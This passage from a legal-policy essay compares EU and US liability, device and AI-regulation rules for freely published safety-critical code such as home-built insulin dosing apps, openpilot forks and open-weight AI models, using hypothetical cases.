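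| Who can use it | Anyone who can build it and has a compatible pump and sensor | People aged six and over with a prescription |
| Who can change the algorithm | Any user | The company, with FDA review for significant changes |

Most of the benefits of clearance come after something goes wrong, and clearance does not guarantee that the code has no dangerous bugs. If the 2019 overdose had involved a cleared system, a company would have had to investigate whether the sensor values or the software had failed. The company could also have contacted the other users, because cleared systems require a prescription.

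The losses matter most to people who had good reasons to build their own systems. Loop users in the study by Lum and colleagues were as young as one, and the clearance does not cover children under six. Home-built systems let users choose lower glucose targets than commercial ones usually offer. Diabetes Canada noted in 2023 that no commercial system approved in Canada allowed targets low enough for pregnancy, when high glucose can harm the baby. Volunteer developers can also release improvements as soon as they are ready, but they can release mistakes just as quickly.

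Cost depends on insurance. In another of Diabetes Canada's fictional cases, a woman builds a system from a donated pump and a linking device that costs about $150. A new pump for a commercial system would have cost her about $4,000 after insurance. Sensors and pump supplies cost her the same either way. But the donated pump is out of warranty, so part of her saving comes from giving up warranty replacement if it breaks.

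People can still build Loop at home, so the clearance gave patients another choice without taking one away.

### Would a ban have been better?

Regulators arguably left patients unprotected. They knew that people, including children, were using software no agency had examined to dose a potentially lethal drug, and they mostly responded by publishing advice. The advice did not make the systems safer for the thousands who kept using them. The result is also hard to call a success because nobody counts the users or most of the accidents.

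Defenders of tolerance reply that a ban would have removed a beneficial treatment without removing the code. The CREATE trial showed the benefit. The code would indeed have stayed online, but that matters less because code can't deliver insulin without a pump. A regulator determined to stop home-built systems would have gone to the pump makers, as ANSM did when it asked them to secure their products. This would probably have worked, though slowly, because many people already had an old pump that accepted outside commands.

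The case against a ban rests mainly on what patients would have lost. Before 2016 they had no commercial system. In 2021, Dickson and colleagues still counted only four approved systems in the UK, not all of them available through the National Health Service. The loss would be smaller today for a patient whose insurance covers a good commercial system, but still large for a patient who can't get or afford one.

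A ban would have had other drawbacks. Diabetes Canada reported a concern that patients may stop seeing their doctors altogether if the doctors won't support their systems, and patients would have more reason to stop if the systems were illegal. Under a ban, Lum and colleagues could hardly have carried out the study that Tidepool planned to use in its FDA application, and there might have been no cleared version.

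Tolerance was therefore probably the better choice, but regulators could have done much more without a ban. In 2019 Oliver and colleagues proposed peer review of the algorithms, a standard set of tests on simulated patients, and a register to track users from before they started until after they stopped. They also proposed a tool for patients and clinicians to report accidents. They wrote that no mechanism for this existed, but that was not true of the United States, where MedWatch accepts reports from both groups. A register could also have counted the people using a system, which MedWatch does not do.

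## The European Union's exemptions for free and open-source software

In 2020, France's regulator threatened people who give away insulin-dosing programs, but it did not explain why giving code away should count as marketing it. EU legislators have since written exemptions for free and open-source software into the Product Liability Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation, which governs insulin pumps and dosing software, has no such exemption.

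Under all four laws, much depends on whether someone supplies the software "in the course of a commercial activity". None defines the phrase, though each states that free supply can be commercial. The European Commission's general guide to product law, the Blue Guide, describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. It advises authorities to consider the regularity of supply, the type of product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. The volunteers behind AAPS are hobbyists, but they have been releasing the app for about ten years, so their supply is hard to call occasional. The guide isn't binding, and most of its advice concerns physical goods.

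### Strict liability for software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Article 4(1) counts software as a product, which settles for Europe a question that American lawyers could not answer about openpilot in 2016.

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the articles, contributing to a project or posting code on an open repository does not put the software on the market unless it is part of a commercial activity. Supply by a nonprofit is normally excluded too. The directive does apply if the developer charges a price, or supplies the software in exchange for personal data and uses the data for anything beyond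 improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Recital 13 goes further and treats "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. Read literally, this would protect even a company that published only source code. But Article 4(1) contains no such exception, and it covers files that tell a machine how to make an object. It would be odd to treat a faulty file for printing a pump's casing as a product but not faulty code for running the pump. A court might also consider that turning the source code into an app takes little work now that AAPS users can build it in a browser. American courts face a similar dispute about code, complicated by free-speech law.

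Under recital 15 of the directive, a company that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. A person injured by the product can claim from the company even if volunteers wrote the faulty code, and the volunteers are not liable under the directive.

Where the directive applies, a developer's usual precautions give little protection. Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability to an injured person, so the warranty disclaimer in openpilot's MIT licence would have no effect on such a claim. Under recital 31, warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable misuse can include a user's lack of concentration. NHTSA took much the same view of the comma one. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer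 can try to rebut this. A company that sold an uncertified dosing system would probably face that presumption.

The exemption does not make hobbyists immune. Article 2(4) leaves national negligence law in place, so a patient could still sue a careless volunteer.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available becomes its manufacturer. A fork of openpilot that raises the steering limit in the safety code would probably be a substantial modification, because it increases the risk. But "making available" again requires a commercial activity, so someone who shares such a fork as a hobby would be exempt.

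The company that sells the device might not be exempt. A manufacturer is liable for other people's defective software if it authorises or consents to the software's supply. Under recital 18, making installation technically possible, or failing to forbid it, does not count as consent. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's developer. comma.ai advertises the comma four in a similar way, so if it supplied the device in Europe, it would have trouble avoiding liability for openpilot by arguing that the buyer installed it. It would have a better defence for forks, especially those it has banned.

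### National laws and the December deadline

The new rules cover products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which the European Union corrected to "after 8 December" in May 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but under recital 40 a substantial software update counts as a new product from the day the update is made.

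A directive binds governments, and an injured person can't normally rely on it against a private company until the country has passed a law to implement it. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve member states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in the other five, including Spain and Greece.

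Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law will apply to apps, other software and AI systems from December 9, 2026 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will probably be a few weeks late, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

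The open-source exemption should be the same in every member state, because Article 3 forbids countries to make their rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it. The German government's draft kept the exemption, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*. Reed Smith found more variation in the rules on evidence, where Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to have complex software presumed defective. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament also disagree about whether to add separate liability rules for AI.

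### Medical device law and free code

The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) began to apply in May 2021, after the German legal opinion and the French warning. Under Article 2(1), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as treating disease. Under Article 2(12), that intention is judged by the label, instructions and promotional material. A developer who labels a dosing app "for research only" and then explains how to connect it to a pump would probably not convince an authority that the app has no medical purpose.

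The commercial test in Article 2(27) covers any supply of a device in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Rule 22 in Annex VIII lists closed-loop systems in class III, the highest risk class. If the supply of such a system meets the test, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence and a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products.

A device supplied non-commercially may still fall under the regulation, because Article 5 also covers devices that someone "puts into service". Under Article 2(29), that happens when a device first reaches its final user ready for use, and the definition does not mention commercial activity. AAPS's refusal to offer a ready-made app may therefore have some legal value, since source code is arguably not ready for use until the patient has built it.

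A strict reading of Article 2(29), however, could cover a parent who builds a system and hands it to a child, which legislators are unlikely to have meant. One argument against this reading is that the definition uses the phrase "has been made available", which may bring back the commercial test. Another is that Article 2(30) defines a manufacturer as someone who markets a device under their own name or trademark, which parents don't do.

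A clinic that builds systems for its patients, as BC Diabetes does in Canada, would be in a weaker position in Europe because it supplies them regularly and as part of professional care. Article 5(5) lets hospitals and clinics make devices for use within the institution, but only if no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs. That condition was easier to satisfy before good commercial systems became available. A pump that a patient wears at home also may not count as used within the institution.

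### The open-source steward

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to operating systems. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. National governments are still preparing for the act. A German parliamentary committee approved its implementing bill on October 14, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

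Like the Product Liability Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also has an intermediate category, the open-source software steward, which Article 3(14) defines as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains an encryption library used by hundreds of companies would be a typical steward.

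Under Article 24, a steward must adopt a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to certify the software or put a CE mark on it, and Article 64(10) exempts stewards from fines. A manufacturer that uses the library must check it with due diligence under Article 13(5), and must report any vulnerability it finds to the library's maintainers.

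The steward category does little for insulin-dosing projects, because Article 2(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation. Device law has no equivalent category, so a foundation that maintained dosing code would either be a manufacturer with full duties or, if its work were not commercial, have no defined role. A steward for medical software could have been useful, since Oliver and colleagues' proposals for peer review and accident reporting needed someone to organise them.

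The act also excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a steering computer that a car's owner adds later.

### AI systems under open licences

The AI Act (2024/1689) has separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished app, and for the general-purpose models inside some of them. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The act still applies to such a system if someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if it falls under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50, which cover things like chatbots and deepfakes.

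This exclusion removes very few duties, because the act places few on AI systems outside those three groups even without an open licence.

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain other EU laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. Article 6(2) adds uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. An AI system that doses insulin automatically would be high-risk because closed-loop systems must be assessed by a notified body. Article 2(2) leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle approval law.

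The AI Act covers a dosing program only if it is an AI system. Article 3(1) requires an AI system to infer how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The act therefore probably does not cover OpenAPS's original algorithm, which patients can follow by hand, but it would cover a version that used a neural network to predict glucose.

The EU changed several of the act's dates in July 2026, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI:

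| Rules | Application date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | August 2, 2026 |
| Two new bans in Article 5 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 |

The National Law Review warned companies against treating the delay as a general pause, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* likewise notes that the amendment withdrew none of the rules already in force. For dosing software, though, the delay means the AI Act's main requirements are still more than a year and a half away.

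### Open models and the people who modify them

A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. Under Article 53(1), its provider must:

- write technical documentation and give it to authorities on request
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

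If a developer publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, Article 53(2) removes the duties to document the model and to inform other companies. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the lighter treatment by arguing that a developer who releases the weights can no longer control how people use them, so more of the burden should fall on those who control that use. That would be a good reason to relax duties to monitor use, but it is a poor reason to relax a duty to write documentation, since a developer can write it just as well after giving up control. The better justification is that other companies can examine an open model for themselves, though the weights alone reveal little about how the developer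 trained or tested it.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a licence is not open enough to qualify for the exemption if it restricts use to research or requires companies above a certain size to seek permission. Teichmann, like many people, lists Meta's Llama among open-source models, but Meta's licence has contained a size limit of this kind. The Commission also denies the exemption to models that the developer charges for.

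The exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this classification if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Under Article 55, the provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the licence. According to Recital 112, compliance may be harder after an open release. A provider can test a model before publishing the weights, but it cannot withdraw downloaded copies if it later discovers a dangerous capability.

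Anyone who changes an open model could in principle become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, a company that fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own data) would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 to become a provider. Fine-tuning typically takes a tiny fraction of that, so hardly any modifiers would qualify. Under recital 109, those who did would have duties only for their changes.

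This test is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing if the aim is safety, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. Teichmann also wants clearer guidance, perhaps based on how much the model's behaviour changes. A risk-based test would catch more dangerous changes, but a hobbyist would find it much harder to know in advance whether a change was covered.

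Under Article 25(1), someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Turning a general chatbot into an automatic insulin controller would have this effect, even with no further training.

Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a provider under the AI Act should also become a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, and vice versa. At present, a company may be one without being the other. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in existing safety law where there is one. Otherwise, the test is whether the change alters the product's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and increases the danger. A company could therefore sell a model it modified using little compute, have no obligations as a model provider, and still be strictly liable if the model injures someone.

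### The same dosing code from three suppliers

Suppose a hobbyist in Germany writes an app that reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. He posts the source code with instructions for building it, charges nothing and collects no data. A company posts the same code and sells a €150 radio link that connects a phone to the pump. A pump manufacturer copies the hobbyist's code into a new pump.

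| | Hobbyist | Company selling the radio link | Pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Exempt, but open to a negligence claim | Probably strictly liable | Strictly liable |
| Medical Device Regulation | Probably outside | Probably needs certification | Needs certification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Outside | Outside if device law applies | Outside because device law applies |
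| AI Act, if the code includes a neural network | Probably outside | Probably high-risk | High-risk |

The hobbyist is fairly safe legally as long as he remains a hobbyist. His legal risk rises if he emails finished apps to patients, because a finished app is ready for use and could count as "put into service" under medical device law.

The company would argue that it gives the code away and sells only the radio. That argument might succeed if the radio had many other uses. If people buy it only to connect insulin pumps, the free code makes the hardware worth buying, and supplying the code looks commercial. The radio link may also be a medical device accessory, which the regulation covers in its own right. Even if a court accepted that the code was separate, the link would still be a product, and Article 7(2) of the Product Liability Directive requires the court to consider how the link interacts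 with other products people can be expected to use with it.

Getting the code for free doesn't release the pump manufacturer from liability. Under the directive, a patient injured by a bug can claim from the manufacturer but not from the hobbyist. If the manufacturer had taken the same code from the company instead, the patient could probably claim the full amount from either of them, because Article 12 makes them jointly liable.

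A patient who builds the hobbyist's app at home has no strict liability claim for a bug in the code. She might have a claim against the maker of her old pump if the pump accepts commands from outside software. According to Recital 32, a security weakness can make a product defective, and under Article 13(1) the maker's liability is not reduced even if another person contributed to the accident. But the maker could argue that she exploited the weakness herself, and Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person is at fault.

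### Donations, paid support and data

The hobbyist's project could gradually become commercial without anyone deciding to start a business, for example if users begin to send him money. Under Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act, donations can indicate a commercial activity if they exceed the cost of the work, but not if he accepts them without intending to make a profit. The Product Liability Directive and the Medical Device Regulation don't mention donations. A court applying them could follow the Cyber Resilience Act's approach, since EU product laws share much of their vocabulary, but it wouldn't have to, and it might well be stricter about dosing software than about a text editor.

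Paid support is equally uncertain. Under the same recital, charging for technical support points to a commercial activity unless the fee only covers costs. Recital 103 of the AI Act is stricter. It withholds the open-source exceptions from AI components that a developer monetises through support, and it doesn't mention an allowance for costs. If the hobbyist charged €50 an hour to help patients with their settings, he could argue that he was selling advice and still giving the code away. A regulator would probably care more that he now earned a living from patients who used his uncertified device.

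Whether collecting users' data makes the supply of free software commercial depends on how the developer uses the data. Under recital 14 of the Product Liability Directive, using crash logs to fix a security hole would not make the supply commercial, but using patients' glucose records to develop a paid product would. Many uses fall between these. For example, comma.ai trains its driving model on recordings from users' cars, which improves openpilot but is not limited to security, compatibility or interoperability. Users can also turn the uploads off, so it is unclear whether they receive the software "in exchange" for their data. This may not matter much for comma.ai, since it sells the device that openpilot runs on. It would matter for a volunteer project that sold nothing and asked users to share their data to train a better dosing algorithm.

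## American liability and free-speech law for people who publish code

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's exclusion for non-commercial software, and no general statute that makes software developers liable. Bills to create such a statute have mostly faltered, according to the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. The liability of a volunteer who publishes steering code therefore depends on tort law, the rules on compensation for injuries, which state courts have mostly made case by case.

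### Why so few open-source developers have had to pay

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) reports that open-source code has attracted little litigation and that legal scholars have not pressed for more. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, cites a review of scholarship on software liability that found no articles in favor of extending liability to open-source developers.

One reason is the kind of harm software usually does. A faulty program tends to cost its users money or data, and since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly enforced contract terms when the loss is purely financial. Nearly every software licence disclaims warranties and limits liability, so a shop whose website goes down because of a bug in a free library will usually recover nothing. Courts are less willing to let a contract decide the case when someone is physically hurt, so developers of control software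 can't rely much on this record.

Strict liability also depends on whether code is a product. In 1991, in a case involving two people who became gravely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. Some courts have since moved toward treating software as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app.

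Strict liability usually applies only to sellers, so someone who gives code away may escape it. This helps a volunteer more than a company. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a manufacturer that gives away one of its products in the course of business is as liable as if it had sold it.

The remaining obstacles are practical. GitHub doesn't require users to give their real names, and the average contributor has neither insurance nor much money. The injured person must also prove that a particular piece of code caused the accident, and many people may have worked on that code. Even the FDA couldn't tell which part had failed in the 2019 insulin overdose. A lawyer who earns a share of the damages would hesitate to take a case that could need a year of investigation and recover little money.

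### Choi's comparison with food and blood

These obstacles don't make people who publish code immune from liability, though many assume that an open-source label does. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the assumption to charitable immunity, which once protected hospitals and other charities from lawsuits. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. A federal appeals court criticized it in 1942, and most states have since abandoned it. Judges saw no reason why the victim of a careless hospital should bear the loss because the hospital meant well, and charities could by then buy liability insurance.

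The doctrine would not have protected most open-source volunteers even at its height, because it covered charitable institutions, not individuals doing good deeds. Choi is therefore criticizing an intuition about open source more than a rule courts apply to it.

In place of the intuition, Choi looks at how the law treats other gifts that can hurt people. Judges gave food donors no special protection. As charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that donors would stop giving, and in the ten years after 1977 all fifty states passed laws to shield them. Congress followed in 1996 with the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act, which protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, except in cases of intentional misconduct or gross negligence (especially serious carelessness). A supermarket has a defence if it gives away bread with mould hidden inside, but not if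 it knowingly gives away meat from a broken freezer.

Infected blood was a harder problem because hospitals could not always detect the infection. Illinois's highest court applied strict liability to it in 1970, and the state's legislature overrode the ruling. Nearly every state now rules out strict liability for blood but lets patients sue for negligence.

Legislators thus reduced liability for both kinds of donor without granting complete immunity, and Choi wants the same for code. Volunteers would be liable either for gross negligence or for professional negligence, which is judged by the customs of competent members of their field. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub would also have duties, perhaps including checking contributors' identities and scanning for known vulnerabilities. Researchers who share code as part of academic work would be exempt. Choi thinks the same principles extend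 to open-weight models. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, takes a similar position on generative AI, proposing the same legal standards for open and closed models and a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

Lawsuits over infected blood are a good precedent for the part of this plan that puts duties on GitHub, but a weaker one for suing the volunteer who wrote the code. Patients have mostly sued blood banks and hospitals, and hardly ever the donor.

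### What liability could cost

Liability might lead volunteers to stop maintaining their projects. Of 11.8 million open-source projects, about 7 million have a single maintainer, and some of these are part of software that millions of people use. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool found in almost all Linux systems, alone and as an unpaid hobby. Under pressure from strangers, he gave one of them the power to change the code, and in 2024 that person added a backdoor. Choi presents the episode as a reason for accountability. It could equally be a reason for caution about imposing liability, because the threat of a lawsuit might have made Collin quit sooner, while the attacker, who probably used a false name, had little to fear from one.

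Choi answers that open source now has too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers, so discouraging casual contributors would do some good. That is plausible for steering software but harder to accept for insulin dosing. Amateurs built automated insulin systems before patients could buy an approved one, and the CREATE trial later showed that their approach worked.

The history of food donation offers mixed evidence on deterrence. Fear of liability reportedly kept Walmart from donating food before the 1996 act, but as of 2006 there was no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the act. Even a very small legal risk can apparently deter people who have lawyers to warn them about it.

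Published code can also spread much further than donated food, because one program can run on a million machines, for purposes its author never imagined. The author could then face claims out of all proportion to the mistake, although tort law already limits this exposure. It mostly excludes financial losses, and the supplier of a component is usually not liable for the finished product unless the component itself is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. This objection to liability is also weaker when someone publishes steering code, because that person knows it will steer cars.

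Finally, the user often has the best chance of preventing an accident. A driver can watch the road, and an AAPS user can lower her limit on active insulin. Choi points out that maintainers often know best how their code works and how it breaks, and this can be true even when the user had the best chance of preventing the accident.

### A driver, a fork and a cyclist

Suppose a man drives a Toyota Corolla with a comma four that runs a fork of openpilot. In this example, the official software sounds an alert after the driver has looked away from the road for 4 seconds. The fork's maintainer found that annoying and raised the limit to 15 seconds. The driver has been reading a message for 10 seconds when the car hits a cyclist from behind. Her losses are $600,000. His insurance covers $50,000, and he has no other money.

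Her claim against the driver is simple because he had to watch the road, with or without driver assistance, and didn't. But if she won, she would collect only $50,000, and less if his insurer refused to pay because of the device.

She would argue that the fork's maintainer carelessly weakened a protection against this kind of accident. Monitoring exists because drivers look away, so he would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable, and the driver's own carelessness would probably not excuse him. comma.ai's rules forbid forks from weakening monitoring, which would help her show what a competent developer does. The rules would help even under Choi's professional standard, because it judges developers by the customs of their field. A strict liability claim would probably fail, because the maintainer sold nothing and isn't in business. A 1997 federal law protects volunteers of nonprofit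 organisations from some claims, but someone who runs a fork alone probably doesn't qualify.

The cyclist must still prove that the change made a difference. An alert at 4 seconds would have given the driver 6 seconds to look up and brake, so her case is strong. If he had looked away for only 3 seconds, neither version would have sounded an alert, and her claim against the maintainer would fail however careless the maintainer had been. A recording from the driver-facing camera could settle how long he looked away, if anyone still has it.

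The upstream developer, comma.ai, is in a better position because it didn't write the change, it prohibits such changes, and letting people modify code is not careless in itself. The cyclist would have a better claim against comma.ai if the driving model, which the fork copied unchanged, failed to detect her because of a mistake that careful testing would have found. comma.ai would reply that it tells drivers to watch for such failures.

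comma.ai also sold the device, and as a seller it looks more exposed. Most American courts let bystanders as well as buyers bring strict liability claims. comma.ai would argue that the device left its factory unable to control a car and that the buyer then installed somebody else's software. The cyclist would answer that comma.ai designed the device to accept any fork from a web address, so it could foresee that some buyers would choose a dangerous one. Courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone substantially alters its product, but many do not if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. The result could easily differ from one state to the next.

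Two cases that Choi discusses come fairly close to this one. Both concern Snapchat, a free app whose speed filter let users show how fast they were moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In Georgia, a man was injured when a driver who was allegedly using the filter at more than 100 mph hit his car. He sued the company, and in 2022 the state's supreme court let his negligent design claim go ahead. A federal appeals court had allowed a similar claim in 2021, ruling that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for their users' content, did not cover the app's design. Neither court found the company negligent.

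How much the cyclist collects also depends on whether her state makes each defendant liable for only their own share or for the whole loss. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the driver, 20% to the maintainer and 10% to comma.ai. If each owes only their own share, she gets $50,000 from the driver's insurer, $60,000 from comma.ai and nothing from the maintainer, who has no money. If each is liable for the whole loss, she can collect the full $600,000, mostly from comma.ai. Her lawyer would work hard to keep the company in the case.

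### What the licence can and cannot do

openpilot's MIT licence disclaims liability, but the cyclist never accepted it, so she hasn't agreed to give anything up. Any duty the maintainer owes her comes from tort law, which can require reasonable care towards people he could foreseeably injure, whether or not they have ever dealt with him.

In the nineteenth century, an injured person could often sue only someone she had a contract with. Courts dropped this requirement early for food and other dangerous goods. In 1905, Georgia's supreme court held that a bottler owed the general public a duty to keep broken glass out of its drinks, even though it had no contract with the people who drank them. A volunteer who argues that he has no business relationship with the people his code injures is making a modern version of the bottler's argument.

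The licence may still defeat or reduce a claim by the driver, who accepted it. comma.ai could also rely on its users' promise to cover its costs, but this driver has no money to pay them. A clear warning might count as evidence that a developer took some care.

### When code counts as speech

The cyclist's lawsuit would come after the accident. A government that wanted to stop the maintainer from publishing his fork would have to deal with the First Amendment, which limits its power to restrict speech.

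In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and never issued another. As Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the most famous ruling that code is speech therefore has no legal force.

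Other courts adopted its reasoning, within limits. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code was protected speech because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. A year later the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. Such a restriction is valid if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than necessary. By 2023, the government had won every code case in which a court applied this test, according to an article that Choi cites.

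The latest major ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a firearm to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted by the gun-advocacy site Bearing Arms, 2026). The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what was expressive about its files.

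Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as helpful to technology companies, because they now know they can win by showing that their code is expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected speech without further proof. The Court turns down nearly all such requests.

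Under the Third Circuit's approach, OpenAPS's design document, which explains the dosing algorithm in prose, is plainly speech. openpilot's source code has a reasonable claim too, because programmers read it, discuss it and learn from it. A finished insulin app, which consists of machine instructions, has a much weaker claim. But a state worried about software that weakens driver monitoring could forbid people to drive with it on public roads and leave the code online, without having to show that the code isn't speech.

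### Are model weights speech?

Weights are harder to classify than source code. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) told a federal agency that the government might have to tailor its policy on open models to the First Amendment. CDT also led a joint comment with Mozilla that cited the encryption cases and warned that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein replied that weights are mostly not speech. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analysing them by computer. People share weights mainly so that machines can use them.

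Researchers may learn a great deal from weights by studying them with software, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make weights speech. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, nearly everything would be speech, because most objects convey information about themselves.

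Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, much as the government can't ban the sale of a video game even though nobody reads the game's machine code. But most users don't need the weights for that, because they reach models over the internet. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win under the test from the DVD case.

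The argument is persuasive for a company that releases weights so that others can build products on them. It is less persuasive for a university team that publishes a small model with a paper so that other researchers can check its results, because the team could point to an intended expressive use of the kind the Third Circuit looked for. The matter remains unsettled, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless.

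### Permission before publication

Bernstein needed an official's permission to publish. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules for speech, because an official can suppress a work before the public has seen it, sometimes just by failing to answer. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there. If a court decided that model weights were speech, a licensing scheme for them would have a better chance of surviving if it included similar safeguards.

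Liability after an accident lets the developer decide whether to publish. The cyclist has to show that the fork's maintainer was careless and that this caused her injury, but not that the fork should never have been published. Choi thinks the First Amendment is unlikely to block claims over harm that software causes when it runs. A court can also order published code taken down, as in the DVD case. That order was lawful, but many other websites already had copies of the program.

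The difference matters more for AI than it did for earlier software. Nobel and colleagues note that governments once tried to restrict narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software. Some licensing proposals for AI would in practice rule out the open release of the most capable models.

Relying on lawsuits alone has serious drawbacks too. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for liability when AI developers release models, partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to others. But he also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating or disclosing dangers, since their own test results could become evidence against them. He concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. For open releases, a rule requiring official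 approval is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A rule requiring developers to test a model and report the results would probably be easier to defend, because they could still publish the weights without permission.

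## Rules and proposals for open-weight AI models

As of early December 2026, no American law required AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, whether they published the weights or kept them and sold access over the internet. The federal government reviewed some powerful models before release, by agreement with their developers, but it reportedly did not review open-weight models.

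### A federal review for closed models

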